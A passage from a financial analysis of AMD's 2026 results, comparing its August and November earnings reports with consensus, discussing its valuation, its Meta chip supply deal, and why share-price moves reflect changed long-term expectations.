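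The ratio is much lower with non-GAAP earnings. In August analysts expected $7.68 a share for 2026, according to Sharma, which would put the November 3 price at 63 times earnings. The stock is still expensive at that ratio, and AMD needs several years of fast growth to justify the price.

Much of that growth has to come from a few customers. 智通财经 reports that AMD agreed to supply Meta with up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years. Spread evenly, the full amount would be $12 billion a year, or nearly a quarter of the revenue AMD expects for 2026. If Meta cut its spending, AMD would need other buyers for a lot of accelerators.

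Su responded to doubts about AI spending by saying that demand still exceeds supply. "Adoption is just starting", she said of AI agents, and she expected demand to grow sharply as they took on more complex work. Customers have already placed orders for the next few quarters, so her evidence is stronger for that period than for the later years, on which the share price mostly depends.

### Why AMD's shares fell in August

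AMD also beat expectations with its second-quarter results in August, but its shares fell. The August figures are from Sharma, and the November figures repeat or add to those above.

| Compared with consensus | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.7% | +2% |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | +3.3% | +7% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | +3% | +5% |
| Capital spending | $808 million, against $309 million | $648 million, against $647 million |
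| Free cash flow | −5.2% | −72% |
| First move in the shares | Down | Up |

Sharma attributes the fall to capital spending. Analysts then more than doubled their third-quarter capital spending estimates and cut their free cash flow estimates by 47%. In November, capital spending matched the new estimate, so it was no longer a surprise.

But if investors cared mainly about cash, they should have been more worried in November, when free cash flow missed by far more. Perhaps they accepted inventory as a sign of coming sales, or the larger profit and stronger forecast mattered more. Intel had also just disappointed them, so a good report from AMD may have come as a relief. Two reports aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

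### What a share price can't confirm

A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, and it moves when those expectations change. If investors expect a company to sell $16 billion of chips next quarter and it forecasts $17 billion, its shares may rise that evening, before it has made any of the extra sales. If it then sells exactly $17 billion, the shares may not move, because investors already expected that amount.

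The fourth quarter alone cannot explain the size of AMD's share price moves. A 7% rise added about $55 billion to the company's market value, but its forecast was only $0.8 billion above consensus, which is worth roughly $0.4 billion of gross profit at a margin of about 50%. Most of the rise must have reflected investors' higher hopes for later years. The fall on November 5 removed about $135 billion, although AMD had reported no problem with its orders or deliveries.

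The first reaction is still weak evidence that investors found the forecast credible. If they had thought AMD was promising racks it couldn't deliver, its shares probably would have fallen. But most investors know only what AMD tells the public, so they can't check whether suppliers will deliver enough memory or whether Meta will accept the racks in December.

Analysts tend to move their estimates toward a company's guidance once the company publishes it, so a new consensus near $17 billion would mostly reflect AMD's own forecast.

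Investors may also expect more than AMD has forecast, because AMD usually beats its guidance. If AMD reports exactly $17 billion and Intel reports $15.5 billion, AMD will have outsold Intel for the first time, but its shares could still fall on the day it reports.
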